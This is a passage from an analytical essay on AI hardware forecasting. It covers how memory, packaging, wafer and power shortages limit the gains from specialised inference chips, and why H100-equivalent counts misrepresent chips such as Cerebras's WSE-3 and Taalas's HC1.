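A company could also save money on serving customers and spend it on training. In Dean's 2024 breakdown, external deployment takes 33% of computing. If that work cost a third as much, the company could move 22% of its computing budget to training runs, making them about 1.5 times as large, which is equivalent to three or four months of growth. But if customers were waiting for more tokens, the company might prefer to use the savings to serve them.

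### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

A better chip design adds to the world's computing power only if manufacturers can make enough of the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. One was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside most AI processors, and the other was advanced packaging, the step that joins that memory to the processor. The supply of processor dies wasn't a bottleneck.

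Dean had predicted this. He expected suppliers to roughly double their raw capacity for both each year but lose part of the increase as stacks got taller and packaging got harder, so he forecast 1.65-fold yearly growth.

Specialised chips that use HBM draw on the same memory supply as GPUs. Suppose memory makers can supply eight million stacks a year, and every AI chip needs eight. The industry can then make a million AI chips a year, whatever their design. If they all do arithmetic twice as fast as a GPU, that year's chips provide twice as much total arithmetic capacity, which helps training. Total memory bandwidth stays the same, so the chips generate hardly any more tokens in decode.

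Each of the 360 HBM stacks on Dean's in-house inference chip delivers two terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for each of the 12 stacks on the R200 Ultra. In a shortage of HBM stacks, the chip's advantage would therefore shrink from sixfold per dollar to 1.25 times per stack. That remaining advantage comes from a newer generation of memory, which GPUs can also use.

Shortages also affect who benefits from a better chip. CSET's *AI and Compute*, written in 2022, when buyers were paying two or three times the retail price for GPUs, warned that the price of computing could rise if demand outgrew supply. GPU rental prices did rise in 2026, although new chips kept getting more cost-effective. In such a market, a chipmaker whose design was twice as efficient could charge nearly twice as much, and its customers would get little more computing for their money.

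A commenter on *On AI and Compute* argued in 2019 that if AI companies paid enough, the industry would build more factories, so total computing power could grow faster than individual chips improved. That has happened, which is why the world's stock of AI chips grows much faster than chip efficiency. But new factories take years to build, and specialised chips don't speed that up.

When electricity is the limit, a chip's energy efficiency matters more than its price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. If the owner can't get more than 9 gigawatts, a chip that uses half the energy per operation still doubles the machine's output, but one that is only cheaper to buy doesn't increase it.

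The main exceptions to these limits are designs that avoid HBM, such as those of Groq, Cerebras and Taalas, which mainly need processor wafers. According to Dean, AI chips used at most about 3% of the capacity of the two most advanced manufacturing processes at TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, in 2023, and should need no more than about 40% by 2027. HBM-free chips could therefore add to total compute without reducing the supply of GPUs. This opportunity may be temporary, because Dean expects wafers to become the bottleneck after 2027 and to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times. HBM-free chips, which need a lot of silicon, would then compete with GPUs for wafers.

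### What H100-equivalents leave out

Even if specialised chips did make a large difference, the usual statistics might not show it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts every chip to H100-equivalents using its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The conversion is simple and works reasonably well for chips with a similar balance of arithmetic and memory, as most GPUs and TPUs have. For more unusual designs, the result depends almost entirely on what the forecaster counts. Using Dean's figures, and the size of a wafer for the area:

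| What is counted | One Cerebras WSE-3, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 0.5 |
| Silicon area | About 57 |
| Cost | 50 to 75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5,800 |

The number of H100s a chip is equivalent to depends on which property you compare. A thousand Cerebras chips have as much memory bandwidth as 5.8 million H100s but only as much memory as about 490, so they can run a small model extremely fast but can hold few copies of a large one.

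Taalas's HC1 is even harder to convert into H100 equivalents. At top speed, it does about a seventh of the 8-bit arithmetic an H100 can do at its peak. An H100 can give a single user of the same model at most about 420 tokens a second at 8 bits, so for that user the HC1 is worth about 40 H100s. But it can't be used for training or to run any other model. Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, so on these figures his count would exclude the HC1.

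Epoch AI warns that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, and its count of AI chips by owner leaves out those from small makers. This could eventually mislead forecasters. If buyers switched some of their spending from GPUs to HC1-style chips, the recorded growth in H100-equivalents would slow while the world's capacity to generate tokens grew faster.

Peak figures also don't measure how much of a chip's speed its owner can use. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists this first among the shortcomings of hardware statistics. Dean assumes that OpenAI used about 10% of its chips' peak speed when serving customers in 2024. An inference chip with the same peak speed that reached 20% would produce twice as many tokens but count as the same number of H100-equivalents.

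A better measure for training is the number of operations a finished run performed. OpenAI calculated this in 2018 by counting the operations in a network and multiplying by the amount of training. As a check, it also estimated the total from the number of GPUs, their running time and an assumed 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 8%. Counting operations gives the same answer on any chip, as long as the forecaster also states the number format, since an operation on 4-bit numbers takes much less hardware and energy than one on 16-bit numbers.

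For inference, the closest equivalent is tokens per dollar and per watt for a named model. Text length, accuracy and speed per user have to be fixed, because changing any of them can make a chip look much better or worse. Statistics on the world's stock of chips could list arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity separately. They could also count chips that run only one model or architecture separately, with an estimate of how long that model or architecture will be in demand.

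Another approach is to track the price of a given result instead of the hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. This figure would reflect any price drop from a specialised chip, even if nobody knew how many H100s the chip was equivalent to. But better algorithms and economic forces such as competition also lower the price. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, they account for only about 11–16% of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. A twofold gain from specialised chips would equal about four or five months of the usual decline, so it would be hard to identify without knowing which chips were used.
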